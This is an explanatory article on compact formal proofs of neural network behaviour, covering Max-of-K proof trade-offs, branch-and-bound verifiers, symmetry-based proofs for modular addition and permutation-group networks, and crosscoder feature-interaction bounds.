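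Gross and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is partly a lack of understanding, because the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten seem to be the parts whose mechanism they couldn't explain. They don't know how the OV circuit copies 64 tokens through a 32-dimensional space. They think a shorter proof would need "a fancier convex hull checking algorithm", probably because a token can have the highest logit only if its output direction is a corner of the convex hull of all the output directions, meaning that it is not a weighted average of the others.

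### Length against tightness in 102 proofs

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on all 151 models. Two are brute force and the cubic proof. Each of the other 100 uses gaps and combines one of ten ways of handling the attention noise, one of five ways of handling the direct path, and a choice of whether to subtract averages when adding up the results.

| Proof | Cases | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
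|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 178,816 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.9531 |
| Gap-based, all tables multiplied out | about 6,300 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |

The natural baseline is to run the model on individual sequences. With the 2²⁵ operations used by the cubic proof, this would certify four sequences by the researchers' estimate of the operations needed per sequence, or about 500 by the lower estimate. Both are far below 0.01% of the inputs. Among the tested strategies, a tighter bound generally required a longer proof. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues show the best strategies as a Pareto frontier, the set of proofs for which no other tested proof is both shorter and tighter.

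The column of unexplained dimensions is Gross and colleagues' attempt to measure how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions are correct. Brute force assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves the 12,800 entries of the five tables, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they call the correlation suggestive.

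Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a proof has to compute every number it leaves unexplained. The correlation also comes mostly from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the gap-based proofs. It is weak among the gap-based proofs themselves. For example, replacing the exact attention noise with the best bound that avoids the full table lowers the unexplained dimensions from 2¹³ to 2¹² but raises the operation count from 2²¹ to 2²².

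Applying one strategy to many models keeps the length of the proof fixed, so it gives better evidence that understanding tightens a bound. In the explanation of attention, a single pattern determines the scores, and this fits some of the 151 models more closely than others. The measure of fit is the ratio of the attention table's largest singular value to its second largest, which averages about 620.

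For the strategy that bounds the attention noise with singular values, tightness rises by about 0.02 for every increase of 100 in this ratio. The ratio accounts for 41 percent of the variation in tightness between models (*R*² = 0.41). With other input lengths and vocabulary sizes, *R*² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. This strategy shows the clearest trend of all those tested, as one would expect, because its bound is calculated directly from the size of what the pattern leaves out.

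When the researchers pooled all the strategies, the relation reversed, and proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds. The slides present this as a puzzle, and the paper identifies it as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The shortest proofs use the most understanding, because without it they would certify almost nothing. They also discard the most detail about the model, which loosens their bounds by more than the understanding tightens them.

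Gross and colleagues also interpret the loose bounds as a sign of gaps in their understanding. Both explanations can be true, and the pooled data can't distinguish between them. Unless a model can be compressed without loss, a shorter proof tends to give a weaker bound, however good the explanation is. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, a good explanation should improve the trade-off between proof length and tightness of the bound. Subtracting averages meets this standard, since it doubles the certified accuracy of the gap-based proof at about the same length.

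### Longer inputs

For four-token inputs, brute force gives the exact accuracy of a Max-of-K model. To test the proofs where brute force is impossible, Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 models, trained with longer inputs and in one case a larger vocabulary. The table shows the models with a vocabulary of 64. For inputs longer than four tokens, the researchers estimated the true accuracy by sampling.

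| Tokens per sequence | True accuracy | Cubic proof certifies | Operations, cubic proof | Operations, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

The cubic proof runs in under two minutes at every length. For 20 tokens, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. In the AXRP interview, Gross compared it to training GPT-4, which vastly understates the computation required, based on the paper's figures.

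The certified accuracy falls with length because a longer sequence is more likely to contain a token close to its maximum. About 94 percent of four-token sequences lack the number just below their maximum, compared with 73 percent of twenty-token sequences. A bound of 88.4 percent therefore means the proof succeeds on more than half of the twenty-token sequences that contain this number. With four tokens, the same arithmetic guarantees success on only about a quarter of such sequences. The difference fits the earlier suggestion that models trained on longer inputs learn sharper attention.

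A larger vocabulary makes the task harder to certify. With a vocabulary of 128 tokens and sequences of ten tokens, the cubic proof certifies 88.2 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for a vocabulary of 64. It also takes about eight times as many operations.

### Branch and bound

Researchers were splitting neural network verification problems into cases long before anyone wrote a compact proof. In the AXRP interview, Gross summed up the earlier state of the art as "interval propagation and case analysis". Much of this work concerns networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input reduces the network to a single linear formula that is easy to check. But as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, a network with *N* ReLUs has up to 2^*N* patterns of signs.

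Branch and bound avoids listing all the patterns. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole region of inputs. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. Knowing the sign tightens the bound in each case and may also determine the signs of other ReLUs' inputs. The verifier splits a case again if its bound is still too loose, and stops splitting it once the bound proves the property.

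Which ReLU the verifier splits on strongly affects how many splits are necessary, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes several rules for choosing. A verifier can also split the input region itself, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. A widely used method called β-CROWN includes the sign constraints in its bounds by attaching a multiplier to each constraint. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, and the verifier adjusts them to tighten it. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), branch and bound with this method is the basis of the leading complete verifiers (those that can settle any question given enough time).

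Branch and bound splits the inputs wherever the current bound is too loose, so it needs no explanation of how the network works. The Max-of-K proofs instead split by tokens that matter to the learned algorithm. If we treated a finished tree of splits as a compact proof, we would measure its length by the work needed to recheck the bounds at the ends of the branches. We would not count the search for good splits, just as we don't count the search for good gaps.

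In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier of this kind to test circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components thought to account for a behaviour. Researchers usually test one by ablating all the other components and comparing the outputs on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead gave the circuit and the full network the same input, and used the verifier to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a small region around each chosen input.

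Hadad and colleagues tried this on small networks for four image datasets. Of the circuits found by sampling, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. All the circuits found with the verifier stayed within it, and they had only about one to three more components on average. Finding each circuit with the verifier took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling. They acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

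These local guarantees cover inputs close to the chosen ones and show that the circuit agrees with the network there, but not that either gives the right answer. The Max-of-K proofs bound how often the model is right over all possible inputs. Getting such a bound from local guarantees would require covering the input space with small regions and knowing the right answer in each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, much as the number of sequences in the brute-force proof grows with their length.

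## Using the learned algorithm to choose the cases

The Max-of-K model has no MLP layer, the block of neurons that most transformers place after attention. Gross and colleagues left such layers to later work, and two follow-up studies studied them using algebra tasks, in which relabelling the inputs changes the right answer predictably. If a network has learned an algorithm with the same symmetry, checking one case is enough to infer the others.

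### Why a ReLU layer multiplies the cases

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around at 59, so 30 + 40 gives 11. They fixed the attention so that both numbers always get equal weight. Each of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer then receives a contribution from the first number, *a*, plus one from the second, *b*. The neuron applies a ReLU to the total and adds a multiple of the result to the logit of every possible answer *c*.

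Without the ReLU, the effects of *a* and *b* on the logits would add up, and a proof could tabulate each number's effect separately. The ReLU makes the effect of *b* depend on *a*. If *a* contributes 10 to a neuron, a contribution of −5 from *b* lowers the neuron's output by 5. If *a* contributes only 2, the same −5 lowers the output by 2, because the output cannot go below zero. A proof that uses no further knowledge of the neurons has to run the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had used this method in *The Clock and the Pizza* to establish what the layer computes.

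### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm "pizza". The network places the inputs *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *ka* and *kb* and averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction *k*(*a* + *b*)/2. The MLP layer doubles this angle to *k*(*a* + *b*), and the output compares the result with *kc* for each answer *c*. The frequency *k* is a multiple of 2π/59. The network uses several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses the multiples 12, 18, 21 and 22.

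Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons double the angle. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and each neuron *i* has its own angle *φ*_i. Apart from a factor that all neurons of the same frequency share, the neurons contribute

Σ *w*_i ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*_i)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*_i)

to the logit for *c*. This sum has the form of a numerical integral. Each neuron is a rectangle with width *w*_i, and its height is the value of a curve at *φ*_i. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum would become

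∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

The cases merge because an integral over a full circle is the same wherever it starts. Substituting *θ* = *φ* + *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 moves the inputs out of the ReLU. The integral becomes cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) times a fixed number, ∫ ReLU(cos *θ*) cos 2*θ* d*θ* = ⅔, plus a sine term that is zero because ReLU(cos *θ*) has the same value at *θ* and −*θ*. A proof about this ideal layer therefore only has to check that the fixed number is positive, instead of checking all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. Gross pointed out in the AXRP interview that the argument hardly depends on which nonlinearity the network uses.

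### The error of the rectangles

The real layer has only about 116 neurons for frequency 12, judging by the average spacing of their angles. To bound the resulting error, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(*x*) as *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The linear half needs no case analysis because the effects of *a* and *b* add. For the other half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. At a distance *t* from *φ*_i, the curve therefore differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2*t*. Adding these differences over all the rectangles gives a single error bound for every combination of inputs and answers. The bound also includes a term for neurons whose output angle is not exactly 2*φ*_i. Computing both terms takes a single pass over the neurons, so the computation for this part of the proof grows at most linearly with the number of parameters.

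The table gives the errors as fractions of the integral's average size. The naive bound treats the whole integral as error.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Naive bound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers had already tightened these bounds. Because the absolute value of a cosine repeats every half turn, they could lay the two halves of the circle on top of each other, which makes the rectangles half as wide. For frequency 18, this lowers the bound from 0.69 to 0.49 with essentially no extra computation.

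The bounds are still 11 to 16 times the true error because they assume the steepest possible slope everywhere and don't account for overestimates in one rectangle cancelling underestimates in the next. By a rough calculation, perfectly even spacing would reduce the bound for frequency 12 from 0.70 to about 0.1, so most of that bound comes from uneven angles and widths. Gross said the group knows which angles the network learned but not why those angles approximate the integral so well.

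The result holds across training runs. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Those 100 models have 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of these the true errors were all below 0.1. The median bound for the 295 was 47 percent of the naive bound.

These results do not certify the model's accuracy. The bound covers only the absolute-value half of the ReLU at each neuron's main frequency, and leaves out the linear half, the biases and the path that bypasses the layer. The omitted parts matter because, for some input pairs, the pizza algorithm scores the right answer only slightly above the others. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, which compensates for this small margin.

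The bounds might be too loose even if a proof handled everything else exactly. Suppose the four frequencies have equal weight and *a* = *b*. In the units of the integral, the right answer then scores about 2.8 higher than the answer 19 places away, but the four bounds together allow an error of 3.7 in that difference.

### Rival explanations of one network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did obtain certified accuracies in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their main task uses the symmetric group S5, which consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing *y* and then *x*, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number for *x* to a number for *y*, applies a ReLU, and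 adds a multiple of the result to each answer's logit.

Two teams had published seemingly contradictory explanations of how networks perform this task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for *x* and *y*, and converts the product back into an answer. They did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron corresponds to a set of answers, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 2 to place 5. The neuron's input is near zero when the right answer belongs to the set; otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour the answers outside the set. They did not specify how active the neuron becomes, or exactly how its output weights vary between answers.

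Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions fit all their models, and that both follow from a more detailed one. In its simplest form for S5, the network assigns a fixed number *v* to each of the five places and has 25 neurons, one for each pair of places (*i*, *j*). Neuron (*i*, *j*) computes

ReLU[*v*(the place that *x* moves to *i*) − *v*(the place to which *y* moves *j*)]

and lowers the logit of every answer that moves *j* to *i*. If the right answer moves *j* to *i*, the two places are the same, and the neuron outputs zero. No neuron therefore ever lowers the logit of the right answer. For a wrong answer, five neurons are relevant, one for each *j*. Their five differences add up to zero, because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the five numbers are distinct, some difference is positive, and the wrong answer loses ground.

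### One forward pass for 14,400 pairs

Relabelling the places shows that a wrong answer's penalty depends only on how it differs from the right one. For a candidate answer *z*, this difference is the combination *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, where *x*⁻¹ undoes *x*. The combination leaves every object in place exactly when *z* is right. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 logits in a different order, and the right answer always has the same lead. If the five numbers are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the smallest penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which comes from swapping two places with neighbouring values, so the right answer leads by 1 on all 14,400 pairs. A proof can find the lead by running the idealised network once, with both inputs set to the rearrangement that moves nothing.

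A real network only approximates this ideal. The verifier (the program *C* of a compact proof) takes the weights and a label for each neuron's role in the algorithm. It checks that the labels have the required symmetry and builds an idealised network from them. It then computes the idealised lead, bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs whose lead exceeds this bound. The proof's length again excludes the search for the labels, which takes several runs of a clustering algorithm.

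Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset explanation. It averages each neuron's weights over the inputs that the explanation treats alike. The explanation does not fix how active the neurons are, so the verifier uses each neuron group's lowest total activity on any relevant pair. The resulting leads are positive but small.

### Bounding the gap to the real network

Both verifiers bound the gap with norms. The logits can differ because of differences in the output weights, the neurons' outputs, or the biases. For the output weights, each verifier computes the length of the vector of weight differences for each of the 120 answers, then multiplies the largest of these lengths by the length of the vector of neuron outputs. It bounds the effect of differences in the neurons' outputs in the same way. The row norm bound for superposed features uses the same argument, which assumes the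 most damaging alignment, here of the errors of all 128 neurons.

Symmetry does not merge the cases in this step, because a trained network's errors need not be symmetric. The verifier still computes the neurons' outputs for each of the 14,400 pairs. It saves computation by not multiplying those outputs by the output weights for all 120 answers, which reduces the leading term from about 128 × 120³ = 221 million multiplications to a small multiple of 128 × 120² = 1.8 million. In the AXRP interview, Gross said that essentially all of the proof deals with error terms, while the calculation on the idealised model takes extremely little computation. He added that the techniques for bounding these errors in Max-of-K had carried over unchanged to both later studies.

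The table gives averages over 100 models trained from different random starting points, where *m* is the number of neurons and *n* is the number of rearrangements.

| Verifier | Cost grows as | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | *mn*³ | 2.20 s | 100% |
| Coset explanation | *mn*² | not reported | 0% |
| Detailed explanation, all 100 models | *mn*² | 0.75 s | 50.4% |
| Detailed explanation, the 55 models that fit it | *mn*² | not reported separately | 91.7% |

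The measured speed-up is only threefold, presumably because fixed overhead takes up most of the time in such short runs. The speed-up should increase with group size, given the growth rates.

### What the certified accuracies measure

Almost none of the models have a bound near the average of 50.4 percent. The bound is close to 100 percent for roughly half of them, including 45 with at least 95 percent, and vacuous for the other half. The 55 models that fit the explanation account for nearly all of the average, so the bounds for the 45 that don't are close to zero.

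Wu and colleagues found that the failing models depart from the explanation in two ways. In some, the numbers that play the role of *v* vary between neurons. These models also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Others lack some of the neurons that the algorithm needs, and the researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum much as the modular-addition network approximates an integral. Either departure breaks the relabelling argument, so the figure of 91.7 percent applies to models selected for meeting the proof's assumptions. It shows that the norm bounds are tight enough when those assumptions hold, which the Max-of-K results had left in doubt.

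The comparison with the coset verifier is the best evidence so far that a better explanation can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. The computation required grows at the same rate for both verifiers, and the coset description is accurate for every model, but the coset verifier certifies nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset verifier may have been harsher than necessary.

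Ordinary experiments had not shown what the coset explanation left out. Stander and colleagues had supported that explanation by altering their network, for example by reversing the signs of its input weights, and observing the effect on accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset explanation cannot apply because 53 is prime and the group therefore lacks the subgroups that the explanation needs. Every alteration changed performance in the same direction as it had in Stander and colleagues' tests.

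The method worked less well on other groups and for other measures of performance. The explanation did not fit 48 percent of the models for the rearrangements of four objects and 78 percent of those for A5, a group containing half the rearrangements in S5. Attempts to bound the loss instead of the accuracy gave no useful results. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training on an arbitrary finite group leads networks to this kind of matrix structure. Such a theory could help identify which structure to look for, but a compact proof would still require checking the particular network's weights.

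### Symmetry outside algebra

Modular addition and the composition of permutations have exact symmetries, which the researchers knew before looking at any weights. Language is less regular, but Gross still expects language models, like the networks trained on those tasks, to ignore some differences between inputs and to treat some groups of inputs alike. His examples are synonyms and two capitalisations of the same word. A proof could treat two texts that differ only in capitalisation as one case and check the network on just one of them.

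The merged cases would be only approximately alike, so the proof would need to bound the difference between them, as it does for the difference between an idealised network and the real one. Gross thought that merging these near-duplicates would probably leave a useful bound, but he expected that most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the bound useless.

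## Proofs built from crosscoder features

Researchers wrote all the proofs described so far by hand, for one model and one task at a time. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Manning-Coe and colleagues try to replace this work with a procedure in which a crosscoder automatically extracts features from a model and a general argument turns them into a bound. The argument is incomplete, but it identifies an error term that researchers can measure and train a crosscoder to reduce.

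### One list of features for every layer

A crosscoder is a dictionary of sparse features that reconstructs a model's activations at many layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) as a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a single layer. The encoder combines the activations of all the chosen layers into one list of feature strengths, *u*, most of which are zero. Each layer *l* has its own decoder matrix *W*_l, and *W*_l*u* approximates that layer's activations. A feature therefore has one strength but can point in a different direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that most feature directions drift substantially between layers, though less than chance would predict.

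The proof depends on this shared list of features because it assumes that the network carries the same features from start to finish and that each layer only moves them from old directions to new ones. If each layer had a separate autoencoder, a proof would also have to describe how one layer's features become the next layer's.

The proof includes the list *u* for every datapoint. Producing these lists requires running the model and the encoder on the whole dataset, but Gross explained in the AXRP interview that this counts as finding the proof, not checking it. The proof's validity doesn't depend on the encoder's accuracy, because the checker confirms that *W*₀*u* lies within some distance *ε*₀ of the vector that enters the model. A badly chosen list therefore loosens the bound without making it false.

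Manning-Coe and colleagues define the loss as the distance between the last layer's activations and the correct output, leaving out the embedding, the unembedding and interactions between positions in the text. The model's loss is then at most the crosscoder's loss plus the distance between the real final activations and the decoded ones. Computing the crosscoder's loss takes one decoding step. This gives an upper bound on loss rather than a lower bound on accuracy.

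### How the error grows from layer to layer

Let *f*_l be the function that layer *l* computes. Suppose the proof has already shown that the real activations at layer *l* − 1 are within *ε*_(l−1) of their reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, the error at the next layer is at most

*ε*_l = *K*_l *ε*_(l−1) + ‖*f*_l(*W*_(l−1)*u*) − *W*_l*u*‖.

*K*_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, it is the operator norm of the weight matrix. The last term, the feature transition error, is the distance from the new reconstruction to the layer's output on the old one.

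The table compares two versions of an invented four-layer network, one with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every layer and one with a constant of 3. In both, the starting error and every transition error are 0.1.

| Constant | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

With a constant of 3, four layers multiply the starting error by 81, so it accounts for 8.1 of the final 12.1. The last transition error accounts for only 0.1. The model that Manning-Coe and colleagues studied has four blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Over those eight steps, the same numbers would give an error bound of 984.

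Lipschitz constants are hard to keep small in real networks. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains that the standard bound for such a layer is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the part it adds. For an MLP layer with ReLUs, this gives at most 1 plus the product of the operator norms of its two weight matrices. The bound can never fall below 1, so a proof that uses it can't account for a later layer shrinking an earlier error.

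*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the product can get even in a model designed to keep it low. The researchers capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training, removed layer normalisation, and changed attention and the residual connections. Their model with 145 million parameters matched the baseline's accuracy of 39.4 percent on internet text, but its Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in its activations was 160, which suggests the model operates far from the worst case. When the researchers held the bound to 10, accuracy fell to 21.2 percent.

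*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. When the attended tokens are far apart, a tiny change in one token can redirect its attention and change the output greatly. The recursion needs only a local constant, valid within *ε*_(l−1) of the reconstruction. But the local bounds reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* grow at least quadratically with input size, so a large error from earlier layers also raises the constant that multiplies it.

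### One dominant feature per neuron

The transition error needs its own bound, but computing it exactly for each datapoint would mean running the layer on each one, which is brute force again. Manning-Coe and colleagues instead approximate the layer by a sum of functions *g*_v(*u*_v), one for each feature *v*. Each function depends only on the strength of its own feature, so a proof can tabulate in advance how far each *g*_v(*u*_v) is from the feature's new position and look up the values for each datapoint. The remaining error, called the interaction error, is the difference between the layer's response to all the features together and the sum of the separate functions.

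In an MLP layer, this error arises because the ReLU of a sum isn't the sum of the ReLUs. Suppose three active features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to the input of a neuron with no bias. The neuron outputs 2.5. If each feature were active alone, the three outputs would be 3, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5.

The proposed scheme treats the feature with the largest absolute contribution to the neuron as dominant and computes the neuron's output as if no other feature were active. In the example, this gives an output of 3. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions, which is 1.5. The true error is 0.5.

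To turn this into an error in the layer's output, the proof multiplies it by the length of (*W*_out)_k, the vector that neuron *k* adds to the output for each unit of its activation. The paper also divides by *N*, the average size of the activations after the layer, so that layers can be compared. With *i* the dominant feature at neuron *k* and *j* any other active feature, the interaction metric is

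*I*(*i*, *j*) = ‖(*W*_out)_k‖ × |*u*_j (*W*_in *W*_(l−1) *ê*_j)_k| / *N*,

where *W*_in is the layer's input matrix and *ê*_j is the vector that selects feature *j*. The expression between the bars is the contribution of feature *j* to the neuron's input.

The case analysis treats each choice of dominant feature as a separate case, in which the proof computes the neuron's response exactly. The rest of the proof is a norm bound. Taking absolute values discards cancellation between features, such as that between −1 and 0.5, just as the worst-case bound on a linear readout did. Using the length of each neuron's output vector also discards cancellation between neurons.

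The metric can be high even when two features do not interact. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with no bias, the neuron outputs 5, the sum of their separate outputs, but the metric still counts the 2. The formula contains nothing about feature *i* except that *i* is dominant. In the paper's list of the twenty most strongly interacting pairs for an ordinary crosscoder, every pair includes the same feature, which responds to words about conflict and plot twists. We would expect this if the metric mostly reflected how large that feature is.

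The metric carries some information about meaning. Manning-Coe and colleagues used it to sort the features of one crosscoder into 73 clusters. They gave a language model descriptions of a few features from a cluster and asked it which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66 percent of the time, whereas random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

The metric also doesn't fully match the proof. The proof requires *g*_v to depend only on the strength of feature *v*, but whether *v* dominates a neuron depends on which other features are active. The experiments choose the dominant feature separately for each datapoint. In the appendix, the researchers say only that they expect the proof could allow this, because similar patterns of dominance recur across datapoints.

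This gap affects the length of the proof. About 20 features are active per token in the crosscoder. Once a checker has the 20 contributions to a neuron, it can add them up and apply the ReLU to get the exact output, which takes about as much work as finding the largest contribution. The scheme therefore saves computation only if the same choice of dominant features works for many datapoints.

A feature that the layer itself computes is another source of error. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that an MLP layer produces when two earlier features are both present. Before that layer, the new feature has no direction of its own and contributes nothing to any neuron, so it can't be dominant anywhere. The scheme therefore attributes none of the layer's output to it, and its appearance counts as error. Removing this error would require a description of the circuit that combines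 the two earlier features, which the crosscoder does not provide.

### Treating more features exactly

A proof could tighten the bound by working out more combinations of features exactly, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with their size. The 1,536 features of the crosscoder in the main experiments form about 1.2 million pairs, 600 million triples and 2 × 10⁴⁵ sets of twenty.

In the AXRP interview, given while the project was under way, Gross described the size of these sets as a choice between a shorter proof and a tighter bound. A proof that considers no combinations has to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, each one then has 99 error terms at full size. A proof that considers pairs can measure each feature against the dominant one. Where three features interact at a neuron, a proof could consider triples only there.

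Gross estimated that the pairwise version would take roughly one forward pass for every pair of features, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of features. For 1,536 features, that is about 2.4 million passes (counting each pair in both orders). The training set has 2.1 million stories, each with many tokens, so the saving in computation over brute force would be moderate at this scale. It would grow with the dataset, because the number of pairs stays the same.

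The Shapley–Taylor interaction index is an established way to divide an output among single features and their combinations. It considers how the output changes as features are added in every possible order. Calculating it exactly requires the neuron's output for every subset of the active features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number.

The appendix proposes a compromise in which the proof treats the *m* largest contributions at each neuron exactly and bounds the rest by their absolute values. Setting *m* to 1 gives the dominant-feature scheme. In the earlier example, setting it to 2 means computing ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and allowing an error of 0.5 for the remaining feature. The error bound falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which is now exactly the true error. (One line of the appendix treats the ReLU of a sum as equal to a sum of ReLUs, when it is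 only an upper bound. The fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input repairs this step.)

### Training features to interact less

The bound also improves if the features interact less. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. Their crosscoder reconstructs the model's activations at 17 points, before and after the attention and MLP layers. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for 30 percent of a neuron's input on average, measured by summed absolute contributions.

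They then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss, equal to the average absolute contribution of all the non-dominant features multiplied by a strength *λ*. The penalty selects a different dictionary for describing the language model's weights but does not change the weights themselves. The table's middle column is calculated from the first, for a neuron with the average share.

| Dominant feature's share | Other contributions, relative to the dominant one | Increase in reconstruction loss |
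|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | 2.3 | none |
| 60% | 0.67 | almost none |
| 80% (*λ* = 1,000) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 92% (*λ* = 2,000) | 0.09 | 25% |

Without the penalty, the part that the proof bounds by absolute values is more than twice as large as the part it treats exactly. At a share of 80 percent, the bounded part is a quarter as large as the exact part.

The researchers also ran ablations, because contributions that make up much of a neuron's input may not account for much of the model's performance. They set chosen contributions to zero at every neuron of an MLP layer, put the result back into the model and measured the loss over 10,000 tokens. Their measure, fidelity, is 1 if the model does as well as it did before the ablation and 0 if it does no better than with the layer's entire output set to zero.

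In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10 percent of the full reconstruction's fidelity for the ordinary crosscoder and 63 percent for one trained with *λ* = 200. The crosscoder with the 80 percent share needed a penalty five times as strong, and its full reconstruction had only half the fidelity of the one trained without a penalty. Removing its dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38, while removing the second largest lowered it by 0.01. The stronger penalty makes the model's computation look simpler, but the crosscoder describes that computation less well.

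These ablations show that the simplification behind the proof is much more accurate for a penalised crosscoder. They are averages over sampled tokens with the missing contributions set to zero, so they don't give a formal guarantee.

The features seem to remain as interpretable with the penalty as without it, since descriptions written by a language model predicted when features were active about equally well in both cases. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction loss was also similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

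In a transformer trained on modular addition, by contrast, reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60 percent. Each neuron in that network has at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. A penalty can remove interactions that result from a poor choice of dictionary, but not those that the computation relies on. To account for interactions of the second kind, a proof needs some other explanation of how the features combine, such as those in the hand-written proofs for algorithmic tasks.

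*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a related penalty but did not attach a proof. It trained one sparse autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs, and penalised the derivatives of output features with respect to input features. Each output feature then depended on fewer input features, with only a slight loss in reconstruction. The derivatives were much sparser in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, which suggests that training creates some of this sparsity. But a derivative describes the response to small changes around an observed input, so a worst-case proof would still have to bound the response to larger changes.

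### From one MLP layer to a whole model

Manning-Coe and colleagues base their claim that their bounds are non-vacuous within a given MLP layer on the dominant feature's share of the neurons' inputs. They do not give a certified loss. Current crosscoders give only vacuous bounds for the whole model.

Part of the problem is that the bounds are loose, since each layer multiplies the error it receives by a worst-case constant. But the reconstruction itself is also poor in later layers. The fidelity of the full reconstruction falls from an average of more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A valid bound on the distance between the reconstruction and the real activations can't be smaller than the distance itself, so better inequalities alone will not be enough. The crosscoder would also have to reconstruct the later layers more accurately.

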